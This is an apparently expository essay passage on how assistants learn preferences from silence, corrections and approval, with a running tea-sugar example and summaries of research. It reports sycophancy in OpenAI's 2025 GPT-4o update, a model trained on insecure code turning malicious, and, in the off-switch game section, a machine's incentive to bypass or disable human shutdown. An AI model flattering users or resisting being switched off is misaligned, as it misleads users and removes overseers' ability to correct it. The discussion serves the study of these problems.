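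Users still let many failures pass without comment. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model review 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It judged that something had gone wrong in 63 percent of them. In 79 percent of those failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and only 12 percent were clearly visible. This is partly because most of the conversations contained a single user message, so the user had no later turn in which to object. In longer conversations, users gave no overt sign of a problem in 50 percent of failures. The tea drinker who stays silent after 70 percent of bad cups is therefore not unusually reticent.

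Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The failure rate fell from about 42 percent to under 10 percent, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But these were single exchanges with no user to react, so they provide little evidence of whether people now speak up more.

Dissatisfied users may also leave. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that people delayed or reduced their later requests after unhelpful responses. Over longer periods, they learned to ask for different things or to word their requests differently. If a tea drinker starts making their own tea, the assistant receives no complaint, and its record of cups accepted without comment looks as good as before.

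### The price of an early check

For a single cup, the assistant was sure enough of a new user's request that asking a question, which carries a penalty of 1, wasn't worthwhile. But if it will make tea for this user for years, a wrong belief can spoil many cups.

Suppose that each bad cup has a 30 percent chance of drawing a complaint, and that the assistant gets the sugar right after the first complaint. If the assistant starts with a wrong belief, it makes 1/0.3, or about 3.3, bad cups on average. If each bad cup counts as a loss of 5, as it did with the sealed travel cup, the total loss is about 16.7. The assistant's chance of being wrong is 6.6 percent before rounding, so its expected loss is about 1.1. Asking before the first cup counts as a loss of 1 and would prevent that expected loss if the answer is reliable, so asking is barely worthwhile.

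The expected loss from continuing without asking falls from about 0.8 after one silent cup to about 0.4 after three. If the assistant is going to ask this user at all, it should therefore ask at the start.

If a user complains about each bad cup with probability r and there are N cups still to make, an assistant with a wrong belief will make (1 − (1 − r)^N)/r bad cups on average. The table gives the expected loss for three kinds of user.

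| Chance of a complaint about each bad cup | 3 cups to come | 10 cups to come | 100 cups to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 30 percent | 0.72 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| 5 percent | 0.94 | 2.63 | 6.52 |

The assistant doesn't need to ask someone who complains about most bad cups, because they will soon correct it. It has the most reason to ask people who rarely complain, even though they seem satisfied. Their silence is weak evidence that a cup was good. If a user complains about 5 percent of bad cups and 2 percent of good ones, three cups without a complaint raise the assistant's confidence only from 93.4 to 94.0 percent.

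The assistant doesn't know how often a new user will complain about bad cups. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the user complains about only 5 percent of them, and otherwise expects 30 percent, its expected loss over 100 cups is about 2.2, so asking one early question is clearly worthwhile. With a sugar bowl on the table, the loss would be much smaller, and the assistant could see whether the user reached for the sugar.

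### When tastes change

Even a reliable answer becomes outdated if the user's taste changes. Suppose the user drinks one cup a day, and each day there is a probability d that they stop wanting one sugar. Each silent cup removes some of the assistant's doubt, and each passing day adds some back. If p is its confidence just before a cup, the two effects balance when

p = (1 − d) × 0.98p / (0.98p + 0.70(1 − p)).

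The solution is p = 1 − 3.5d, where p is the level at which the assistant's confidence settles and d is the chance each day that the user's preference changes. If d is 1 percent, confidence levels off at 96.5 percent, however many more cups the user drinks without complaint. The remaining doubt is too small to justify a question, so the assistant can keep relying on this user to complain when something is wrong.

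The assistant needs to ask a user who never complains occasional questions for as long as their taste might change. Suppose each question counts as a loss of 1, each bad cup counts as a loss of 5, and d is the chance that the user's taste changes at any given cup. If the assistant asks once every N cups, the average loss per cup is about 1/N from questions plus 5d(N − 1)/2 from bad cups served after a change. For a taste that changes about once in a thousand cups, the loss is lowest when N is 20, at about 0.1 per cup, compared with 1 if the assistant asks every time.

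Some preferences change because the user is still discovering what they like. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, an assistant that assumed people's choices reflected settled tastes, apart from occasional mistakes, could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

The learning methods of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues can handle preferences that change from round to round, but they need more feedback than a tea drinker who rarely comments would give. After every round, the assistant in their model sees the reward its action earned, though not what other actions would have earned. Their guarantee therefore doesn't show that an assistant can keep up with changing tastes when the user only complains occasionally.

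### Asking people who are busy

In *Verbally Soliciting Human Feedback in Continuous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), Candon, Zhou and colleagues tested ways to request feedback from people who were busy with something else. They had 71 people play Space Invaders alongside a small humanoid robot and asked them to help train it as a teammate by pressing one key for "good job" and another for "bad job". The median was about four presses a minute, though some players gave no feedback in a game and others pressed constantly. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon said that people gave little feedback because they were focused on playing.

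In two of the six games, the robot reminded players to give feedback. Some heard the reminder just before the robot first crossed the screen to help them, and others heard it afterward. In the ten seconds after the reminder, players who heard it beforehand gave feedback at 22 presses a minute, compared with 12 for the others. They also responded sooner, after about three seconds instead of six. Candon and colleagues think the early reminder drew people's attention to the new behavior while they could still watch it. A tea assistant could similarly say, "This is a new brand, so tell me if it needs more sugar," as it hands over the cup.

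Reminders became less effective with repetition. The rate in those ten seconds fell from about 20 presses a minute in the first game with a reminder to 14 in the second. Saying "we" instead of "I" did not produce more feedback, but players who heard "we" thought their feedback was more helpful and found the robot less annoying.

In the game, 83.5 percent of the feedback was positive, but the Google developers' reactions were mostly negative. The players had been asked to rate the robot and could praise it with one key, while the developers were trying to get their work done. An assistant shouldn't assume silence means the same thing in both settings. Where people mostly speak up to praise, silence could be a mild sign that something is wrong.

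An assistant can also watch for reactions that take no effort to give, but these are easy to misread. Candon told AIhub that in an earlier online study, one player looked confused and upset, which might have seemed like a reaction to the robot, but she had just lost a life in the game. Similarly, a user who frowns while drinking tea may be reacting to an email.

The time someone takes to answer may be easier to use. Li's *Personalizing Robot Assistance under Uncertainty about the Human* presents a method that learns from both what people choose and how quickly they choose it. In simulations, it reduced mistakes about a person's favorite option by up to 55 percent without asking them for anything more. A user who says "one" immediately probably cares more about the amount than one who pauses to think.

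### Making each question count

A question that isn't worth asking for a single task can be worth asking if the answer will guide an assistant through many later ones. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, by Vats, Zhao and colleagues, applies this idea in COIL, a planning method for a robot with a series of jobs. For each job, the robot can act by itself, hand the job to the person, ask them to teach it a skill, or ask how they want the job done. COIL assigns each kind of request a penalty that represents the person's effort.

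The method adapts a standard problem in warehouse planning. Opening a warehouse is expensive, but it can then supply many customers. Similarly, teaching a robot a skill takes effort once, but the robot can then use it for many similar jobs. The planner looks for the combination of skills to learn and jobs to hand over that takes the least effort across all the remaining jobs.

COIL decides whether to ask about a preference by applying the value-of-information rule to all the remaining jobs instead of just the next one. By the same reasoning, "one sugar, whatever the mug?" can be a better question than "one sugar today?" because the answer applies to more cups.

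Vats and colleagues found that COIL's total costs were 12 to 20 percent lower than those of the best competing method in simulated manipulation tasks, and 23 percent lower when a real robot packed objects from a conveyor into bins. COIL also stopped requesting lessons in skills that the robot repeatedly failed to learn. But COIL is given the sequence of jobs in advance and learns a preference from a single answer. A tea assistant has to estimate how many more cups it will make and how long an answer will remain true.

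### Checking the assistant's confidence

Whether the assistant should ask for feedback or stay quiet depends on its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated assistant is 93 percent confident in its judgments, about 93 percent of them turn out right.

Suppose an assistant checks this by recording its confidence before making each of 350 cups for many different users, who then say truthfully whether the sugar was right.

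| Stated confidence | Cups | Right if well calibrated | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 50 | 30 | 31 |
| 80 percent | 100 | 80 | 78 |
| 93 percent | 200 | 186 | 164 |

The small differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. In the third row, the assistant was overconfident, since it was 93 percent sure but right only 82 percent of the time. At 82 percent, the expected long-run loss from a wrong belief about a new user is about 3 instead of 1.1, so asking a question early is well worthwhile.

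You can't tell from one cup whether the assistant is overconfident. A well-calibrated assistant that is 93 percent sure should still make a bad cup about 7 times in 100, and an overconfident one that is right only 82 percent of the time will still make mostly good cups. Telling the two apart with a 5 percent chance of error either way would take about ninety cups.

The assistant must also know which cups were right. If it counted every cup that drew no complaint as a success, it would miss most of its mistakes. Of the 36 bad cups in the third row, about 11 would draw a complaint, as would about 3 of the 164 good ones. The overconfident assistant would count the other 186 as successes, a rate of 93 percent, and conclude that it was perfectly calibrated.

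It can avoid this by asking about a random sample of cups, perhaps one in twenty. The sample should be random because an assistant that asks only when it is unsure would never test the beliefs it holds most firmly. An assistant with many users can spread these questions among them, so each person rarely gets one.

However, pooling everyone's results can hide large differences between users. An assistant that always guesses the taste of a 90 percent majority, with 90 percent confidence, is well calibrated overall but always wrong about the minority. Checking calibration separately for each user would reveal this, but it would require many more answers from each of them.

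### Learning before or during use

Many systems gather most of their feedback before anyone uses them. In reward learning, developers collect people's judgments or demonstrations, estimate a reward function from them, and then build a system to pursue it. In an assistance game, the assistant learns while it acts. It can boil the kettle before asking about sugar, because the user will need hot water either way, and skip the question if the user decides to have coffee without sugar. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues (2020) showed such an assistant could satisfy people's preferences better than one built through traditional reward learning.

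Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, point out that people often provide rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when they know least about what would help the system. A tea drinker asked to list every preference in advance might not mention the large mug, but would think of it when the assistant took it from the cupboard.

*AssistanceZero* provides some experimental support. In simulation and with real people, its assistants outperformed those trained in other ways, including a process modeled on how developers usually train chatbots. These assistants trained mostly beforehand, with simulated people, so an assistant can combine learning in advance with learning during use. The early training can teach it how to find out what a new user wants.

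Learning during use can also make an assistant worse. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small language models shopped for simulated users, with 30 tasks a day. Each night, the models trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. When the judge knew the true outcomes, the average score on a separate test rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week.

Constant feedback was not always necessary. In one version, the judge accepted an attempt only if the user had clearly approved of it, and it treated silence as no verdict. Each model learned from at most seven attempts in two weeks, yet three of the five ended with scores of 54 to 61, while the other two ended at 14 and 19. Most of the improvement came from learning to complete a purchase, which was fairly easy to learn.

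Misread feedback did far more damage than missing feedback. When simulated users reacted more like real people, some thanked the assistant for trying and then gave up. One automated judge counted these thanks as approval, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed after the first night's training. With a stricter judge, four of five models stayed near the top score for two weeks. They then declined steadily, although nearly all the attempts they learned from were real successes. Kongsilp doesn't know why, but they were learning from only about two attempts a day.

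Thanks were even less reliable when users couldn't see the result. In a customer service test, 80 percent of the conversations the judge accepted were failures, because simulated customers had sincerely thanked the assistant without knowing that it hadn't completed their request. A tea drinker can taste whether the sugar is right, but someone who asked an assistant to change their flight may not discover a mistake until they reach the airport. The assistant would learn more by checking the booking than by asking whether they are happy.

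## What should the assistant learn from a correction?

Suppose the assistant makes tea with one sugar in a large mug. The user tastes it and says, "Two, please." The assistant should add a spoonful straight away, but it can't tell from the correction how much sugar to put in tomorrow's tea.

### How far a correction reaches

The user may want two sugars from now on, only in this large mug, or only today, perhaps because they slept badly. Suppose the assistant gives these meanings probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The second is slightly more probable because the large mug is the obvious difference from the small cups in which one sugar seemed right.

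The next day the user asks for tea in a small mug and doesn't mention sugar. The assistant adds one spoonful and leaves the bowl beside the mug. A user who wants two spoonfuls from now on will add another with probability 0.95. The probability is 0.05 for a user who wants two only in the large mug, and 0.2 for one who wanted two only yesterday, because whatever prompted the change may happen again. If the user adds a spoonful, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.285, 0.02 and 0.06. Dividing 0.285 by the total, 0.365, raises the probability of "from now on" to about 0.78.

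| What "two, please" meant | Before the next cup | User adds a spoon to a small mug | User leaves a small mug alone | User adds a spoon to another large mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From now on | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Only in the large mug | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Only today | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

The last column shows what happens if the user picks the large mug again. Under either of the first two meanings, the user would add a spoon with probability 0.95. If the user does add one, the assistant can nearly rule out "only today", but the odds between "from now on" and "only in the large mug" stay at three to four, where they started. However many large mugs the user sweetens, the assistant learns nothing about small ones. It has to infer the scope of a correction, which requires seeing the user in different circumstances or asking.

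Serving one sugar with the bowl is a good way to find out, because the assistant can see whether the user adds more. The losses used earlier were 0.5 for having to add a spoonful and 5 for a cup that is too sweet. With those losses, serving one sugar in the small mug has an expected loss of about 0.18, compared with 3.2 for serving two.

The same losses make the assistant slow to change its default. It should start serving two spoonfuls in small mugs only when it is about 91 percent sure that two is right. After the user adds a spoonful once, the assistant is 78 percent sure they will do so again, so it still serves one. After the user does this a second time, it is just under 92 percent sure, and it switches. By then the user has sweetened two cups themselves, which is about as much trouble as answering "two from now on?" would have been on the first day.

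### A push on a robot's arm

Roboticists studied corrections of this kind before chat assistants had memories. In Skeptic's *AI and Uncertainty* (2024), the journalist Maggie Jackson describes two video clips from the lab of the Berkeley roboticist Anca Dragan. In one clip, a robot arm carries a coffee mug high above a table, and a student pushes the arm down because the mug would break if it fell. When he lets go, the arm rises to its old path. In the other clip, he pushes the arm down once, and it stays a few inches above the table for the rest of the trip.

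Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, explain how a robot can learn from the push. The robot scores each possible path on features such as its height above the table, multiplies each feature by a weight, and follows the path with the best total. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the person wanted. It then changes its weights:

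new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path).

Here α sets how much one push changes the weights. If the planned path scores 0.8 for height, the bent path scores 0.5 and α is 1, the weight on height falls by 0.3, and the robot plans a lower path for the rest of the trip. The rule approximates Bayesian updating but keeps only the most probable set of weights, so the robot has no record of how uncertain those weights are.

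Ten people tried this learning robot and one that gave way when pushed but then went back to its plan. They had to teach the robots to hold a cup upright, carry it close to the table and keep it away from a laptop. Teaching the learning robot took less force and time. On a seven-point scale, people rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, but they didn't find it more predictable. The researchers had shown participants which path to teach, so the experiment tested whether people could communicate a goal, not whether the robot could discover their own preferences. It also covered only the movement in progress. Bajcsy and colleagues left open when a robot should apply what it has learned to a new task, which is the question the tea assistant faces the next morning.

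A push can also change more than the person intended. Someone who presses the arm down may accidentally tilt the cup, and a robot that learns from every part of the push will infer that they like it tilted. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) had the robot change only the weight of the feature that the push affected most. In a simulation, a clumsy user then made corrections in 3.56 time steps instead of 5.24.

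Twelve people then compared the two rules on a real robot arm. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, learning about one feature at a time gave a more accurate result. When only the height was wrong, this rule preserved the angle better but learned the height less well. In general, people thought the one-feature robot needed less undoing. A complaint such as "bitter" poses the same problem for a tea assistant, because it could be about the sugar or the brewing time. Changing both might fix the tea, but it wouldn't show which change had helped.

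Sometimes several corrections make more sense together. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that a robot loses information by treating each push as an independent event. If a user asks for a second sugar and later asks the assistant to take the teabag out sooner, the two requests together suggest more clearly than either alone that the tea was too bitter.

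### Corrections that fit nothing

A robot can also misread a push because its model leaves out what the person cares about. If the model has no feature for height above the table, the robot will attribute a downward push to whatever features it does have. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out that tracking uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because the robot only compares its hypotheses with each other. It should also check whether any of them is right.

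Their robot estimates a number β, which measures how well its best explanation fits the person's behavior. As in inverse reward design, a higher β means the person's behavior fits the stated goal more closely. If someone pushes hard in a direction that makes little sense under any goal the robot can represent, β is low and the robot barely changes its weights.

In a test with twelve people, this robot did about as well as an ordinary learning robot when its model contained the relevant feature. When the feature was missing, it ended closer to the path people wanted than the ordinary robot did, and people reported less unintended learning. It avoided learning a false preference but still couldn't learn the missing one.

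Even that protection failed when two features were correlated. The researchers asked people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, a preference the robot's model didn't include. Some of the paths also avoided a laptop, which the model did include, so the robot became confident that those people cared about the laptop. Similarly, if a tea assistant's model doesn't include honey, it might conclude that a user who pushes the sugar away wants less sweet tea, when they actually want honey instead.

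Bobu and colleagues expected this problem to get worse as models become more expressive, because an expressive model can fit some explanation to almost any single correction. A language model, for example, will nearly always produce a plausible reason when asked why a user changed a sentence, so the assistant needs varied evidence before it relies on that reason.

### Same taste, different mug

If the user wants two sugars in the large mug and one in the small mug, their taste may not have changed. The large mug holds about twice as much, so two spoonfuls make the tea equally sweet.

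*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) builds this idea into a robot's model. In its example, a robot works near a stove, and the robot's distance from it matters a lot when the stove is hot but not when it is off. The person values safety equally in both cases. The robot therefore learns separately how context changes the importance of each feature and how the person trades one feature against another.

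A person teaches it by picking which of two situations better respects a single feature. If the feature is "distance from the laptop", a robot holding an empty mug near the laptop respects it better than one holding a full mug there. The person can also answer that the two situations are equivalent, from which the robot learns that a difference between them is irrelevant.

In simulations, the method reached the same accuracy as the alternatives with a tenth as many questions about overall preferences. But all the methods had first used 100 or 300 comparisons to learn their features, so the total saving was smaller. Twelve people then taught a simulated robot how to carry utensils. They rated its behavior higher after 50 comparisons than after 25, with little further gain at 100. When the robot carried something sharp near a person, six of them wanted roughly the same thing, and the other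 six had five variations among them. A default learned from other users would therefore have suited only about half of them.

An assistant that learns "the same sweetness everywhere" can work out that a mug holding one and a half times as much tea needs a spoonful and a half, while one that stores "two in the large mug" as an exception has no basis for choosing an amount for a new mug. The broader lesson is more useful if it is right, but if the user just likes sweeter tea at the office, it will lead the assistant to get other mugs wrong too.

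### Learning from edits

People often correct writing assistants by editing their drafts. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) treat these edits as evidence of preferences the user never stated. Their framework, PRELUDE, counts how many word fragments the user inserts, deletes or replaces in each draft, and the assistant tries to keep the running total low.

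CIPHER works without changing the language model's weights. When the user substantially edits a draft, CIPHER prompts the model to describe a preference that would explain the change, such as "bullet points". It stores the description with a numerical summary of the document the user was working on. For a new document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their stored preferences and adds the result to the model's instructions. If the user barely edits a draft, CIPHER keeps the preference it used for that draft.

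The researchers tested it in 200 rounds of summarizing documents and 200 rounds of writing emails. GPT-4 played a user whose preferences depended on where the text came from. This user wanted Wikipedia pages as bullet points and news articles as stories for young children. The assistant saw the text but not its source.

| Method | Total editing, summaries | Total editing, emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
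| One general preference, learned from early edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One general preference, updated after every edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Best version of CIPHER for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Told the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by nearly a third for summaries and by 73 percent for emails. The methods that learned one general preference did worse on summaries than an assistant that learned nothing. Gao and colleagues suggest that learning a wrong preference leaves the assistant further from what the user wants than learning none. An assistant that hears "two, please" about the large mug and applies it to every cup could make the same mistake.

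CIPHER deals with scope by assuming that similar documents call for similar preferences. This works when the relevant difference is visible in the text, but it wouldn't help if the user wanted a gentler email because the recipient had just lost their job and the notes didn't mention it. The evidence from real people is also thin. Three people edited summaries to match preferences the researchers gave them, and made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's summaries as to those from an assistant that had been given the preference.

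### Writing the correction down

Many assistants store corrections as notes, and a note's wording can accidentally determine how broadly the correction applies. *The Memory Trap* (2026) distinguishes two errors, writing a note that is broader than the conversation justified and applying an accurate note outside its stated scope.

Suppose the user wanted two sugars only in the large mug, which they use for one cup in five. An assistant that follows its notes exactly makes every cup correctly if it writes down "wants two sugars in the large mug". If it shortens the note to "wants two sugars", it gets four cups in five wrong, and nobody reading the note later could tell that the mug mattered.

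*MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that sorts corrections into task-temporary, scenario-specific and long-term ones, which roughly match the three meanings of "two, please", and stores each scenario-specific correction with its conditions. Sorting helps only if the assistant has enough evidence to choose a category, and after a single cup of tea it doesn't. A better note would record what happened: "Asked for two after tasting one, large mug, Tuesday." The assistant could then go back to that record when the user sweetens a small mug.

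Even an accurate note may not change what the assistant does. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which users had corrected coding assistants, and built 19 new tasks where 29 of the preferences from those corrections applied. With no record of the corrections, six models followed 31.6 percent of the preferences on average. With Mem0, a system that stores past exchanges and retrieves the relevant ones, they followed 42.5 percent. Giving the models a written list of all the rules raised this to 55.0 percent, and giving them only the relevant rules worked about as well. Sometimes a model repeated a rule in its plan and then broke it.

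The models did best, at 70.1 percent, when the rules came with conditions for when they applied and a separate program checked the work against them. TellOnce builds such rules from ordinary corrections. It classifies each correction as lasting or temporary, records its scope and exceptions, and compares it with existing rules. If the meaning or scope remains unclear, the rule stays inactive. The assistant is also told to put the user's current instructions before anything it has learned.

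In tests with simulated users, assistants broke fewer preferences with TellOnce than with any other memory system tested. On one set of office-style tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 39.2 percent of preferences with TellOnce, compared with 81.5 percent with the best alternative. On travel planning, the rate fell only from 15.6 to 12.6 percent, which could be chance. These assistants remembered corrections more easily than they followed them, and even with TellOnce, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 68.8 percent of the preferences on the office-style tasks.

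### Notes, steering and retraining

Some preferences are hard to put in a note. A user may keep asking for missing steps in an explanation without ever stating a rule. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, try to capture such habits without describing them in words. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. UPSHIFT compares the numbers for the model's first reply in a conversation with those for a reply it wrote after the user's feedback. Averaging the differences over S conversations gives a direction for that user:

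v = (1/S) × Σ (h_after − h_before).

When the user asks something new, UPSHIFT adds a small multiple of v to the model's internal numbers as it writes. The hope is that the conversation topics will average out, leaving the changes the user repeatedly asks for.

The researchers tested this on 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. Each had 60 conversations with the model and then received answers on ten new topics. Another language model, playing the same user, compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The best version of UPSHIFT raised the rating of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 1364 to 1605. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that size means the higher-rated model would win about four in five comparisons. A larger model improved by a similar amount.

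Much of that gain may not have come from personalization. In a separate check with five of the users, steering with a user's own direction beat steering with another user's by only 32 to 72 points on the smaller model and 37 to 105 on the larger one. The simulated users probably asked for many of the same improvements, so even another user's direction moved the answers toward what they wanted.

A single direction also can't represent a preference that depends on context. If a user asks for more sugar in large mugs and less in small ones, the average may be close to no change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest choosing among several directions according to the task.

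Steering doesn't change the model's weights, but developers can also retrain a model on a user's corrections. Retraining can teach the model patterns that would be difficult to write down, and it doesn't depend on the model finding and following a note. Gao and colleagues argue against retraining for individual users because keeping a separate model for each of millions of people would be expensive, and training a model after its safety tests could invalidate the results.

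Retraining can also generalize in strange ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) cites research in which a model trained to write insecure code behaved maliciously in conversations unrelated to code. A wrong lesson can do damage quickly. In Kongsilp's experiment, some of the shopping assistants collapsed after one night of training on misread thanks.

For a preference about sugar, a readable note is clearly better. The user can see it, add "only in the large mug" or delete it, and the assistant can record the date and circumstances. If the correction is stored as changed weights or a steering direction, the user can see only how the tea turns out. They can correct the assistant again, but they can't find out which earlier correction it misunderstood. Retraining makes more sense for general skills, such as checking what a correction covers, because developers can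 test those skills before anyone uses the model.

### Showing users what the assistant inferred

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether people can usefully correct a model's conclusions about them. Someone may pick one film over another for its humor, cast or plot, and the choice alone doesn't show which. The researchers had a language model propose reasons for many such choices and group those reasons into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and action intensity. They then linked each dimension to the numbers a preference model uses, so they could translate that model's conclusions into plain language.

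One experiment had 450 people judge moral dilemmas, and another had 449 people choose films. Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, some people saw three conclusions the model might draw from it. One group could keep or remove each conclusion, and another could move it along a scale from "skip" to "love". The researchers then measured how well the model predicted choices it hadn't seen.

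Using the named dimensions improved predictions by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with the same number of random dimensions. Letting people keep or remove conclusions added another 4.5 points for dilemmas but nothing for films. The scale added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The edits helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from, and less as it had more. An assistant would therefore gain most from showing its conclusions when a user is new or has just made a correction that it could interpret in several ways.

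People also preferred the profiles that took their edits into account. This included the film profiles from the group that could only keep or remove conclusions, even though those edits hadn't improved the predictions. A profile can look right to someone without helping an assistant choose for them. If a user approves the note "likes sweet tea", the assistant should still notice whether they add sugar.

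An editable note is useful even when it doesn't improve predictions, because it lets the user state the scope of a preference directly. The assistant could show "Two sugars in the large mug; not sure about other mugs", and the user could change it to "two everywhere". The assistant should act on that edit as it would on any other stated preference, while remembering that the user may have been thinking only of the mugs at the office.

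### Learning too much from approval

An assistant can learn too much from praise as well as too little from a correction. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later wrote that this was the wrong call.

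Suppose users thank the tea assistant after 60 percent of good cups and 40 percent of bad ones. A "lovely, thanks" then multiplies the odds that the sugar was right by only 1.5. Now suppose that adding "I made this one specially for you" raises both rates by 20 percentage points. An assistant rewarded for thanks will learn to say this with every cup, although it doesn't improve the tea. An assistant that treats thanks as evidence should give each one slightly less weight, because it now multiplies the odds by only 80/60, or about 1.33.

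An assistant can make the same mistake with what it remembers about a single user. Wang and colleagues warn that people may prefer unwarranted confidence or flattery, and that a method that steers toward whatever a user likes will produce more of it. An assistant that learns from corrections therefore needs to know what kind of thing the user was correcting.

### Tastes and facts

A user who asks for two sugars in their tea is the authority on how sweet they want it. It may be unclear whether they misspoke or how long the preference will last, but the assistant has no independent standard for judging the preference wrong. If the user says that green tea contains no caffeine, the assistant can check that claim against the facts, and it is false however confident the user is.

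The assistant can apply Bayes' rule to both remarks. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that green tea contains caffeine, and that people are five times as likely to deny this when it is false as when it is true. The user's denial should lower its confidence to about 95 percent. Hearing the denial again should change very little, because someone who is mistaken will usually repeat the mistake. But if the user reads "decaffeinated" from the packet, the assistant should change its mind about that tea at once. The assistant is being sycophantic if it gives way because the user is displeased or persistent, rather than because the user has given it a reason.

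An assistant with memory can confuse what a user believes with what is true. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of sycophancy in assistants with memories, includes a user who credits Albert Einstein with the saying that it is insane to keep repeating an action and hope for a new outcome. When the assistant has to judge who said it, remembering the user's belief can make it more likely to give the familiar but doubtful attribution. The belief is useful for knowing what this user thinks and might help the assistant explain the correct answer tactfully, but it is poor evidence that Einstein said it.

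The benchmark also covers cases where the assistant wrongly applies one person's preference to others. For example, one user likes to decide quickly once a workable option appears. That is a good reason to give them short lists, but it doesn't justify rushing a decision they share with other people.

A user can have authority over what the assistant does without being right about the facts. If they want green tea at bedtime because they think it has no caffeine, the assistant should tell them it does, then make the tea if they still want it. Similarly, the user might say, "You gave me two sugars yesterday, so do the same again," when the assistant's record shows it gave one. The assistant should mention the record, because the user may have enjoyed yesterday's tea with one sugar and want that again.

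## Does uncertainty keep an assistant willing to be corrected?

An assistant can learn from a correction only if it lets the user make one. A user who dislikes how much sugar an assistant put in the tea can pour it away, but safety researchers study machines that people might find much harder to overrule. A machine that is certain of its goal learns nothing about the goal from a person who objects. It also has a reason to prevent the objection, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A machine that is unsure what the person wants may have a reason to listen.

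### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a very small assistance game. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once covers anything that bypasses the person, including disabling the switch.

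A person with perfect judgment allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

Δ = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] ).

The advantage of waiting over switching itself off is the benefit the robot would otherwise miss, and the advantage of waiting over acting at once is the harm it would otherwise risk. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is fairly confident that the action is good.

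This works because the person's decision depends on U. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to wait.

Suppose the assistant holds a second spoonful of sugar over the regular's travel cup and waits for a nod. Adding it is worth 5 if the user wants two sugars and −5 if they want one, and leaving it out is worth 0. When the assistant is evenly split, waiting is worth 2.5 on average, while adding the sugar immediately is worth 0. A reliable answer to a question was also worth 2.5 in that situation, because proposing an action is a way of asking about it. Waiting would gain only 0.35 over adding the sugar immediately if the assistant were 93 percent sure that the user wanted two, and nothing if it were certain.

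### Booking a hotel

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, recounts an example from Russell's *Human Compatible* in which an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. It thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. The average is 10, so booking at once is better than doing nothing.

If the assistant proposes the hotel first, there is a 60 percent chance that the user approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. There is a 40 percent chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. Proposing is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18. This is 8 more than booking without asking, because she prevents the bookings that would have been worth −20 on average.

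The gain shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain. The first row of the table is Russell's example, and the other rows keep the average at 10 but narrow the range. The last column shows how often the user can give the wrong answer before asking her stops being worthwhile, assuming she is equally likely to get any decision wrong.

| Possible value to the user | Book at once | Propose first | Gain from proposing | Error rate that removes the gain |
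|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31 percent |
| −20 to 40 | 10 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 20 percent |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 10 percent |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | no errors needed |

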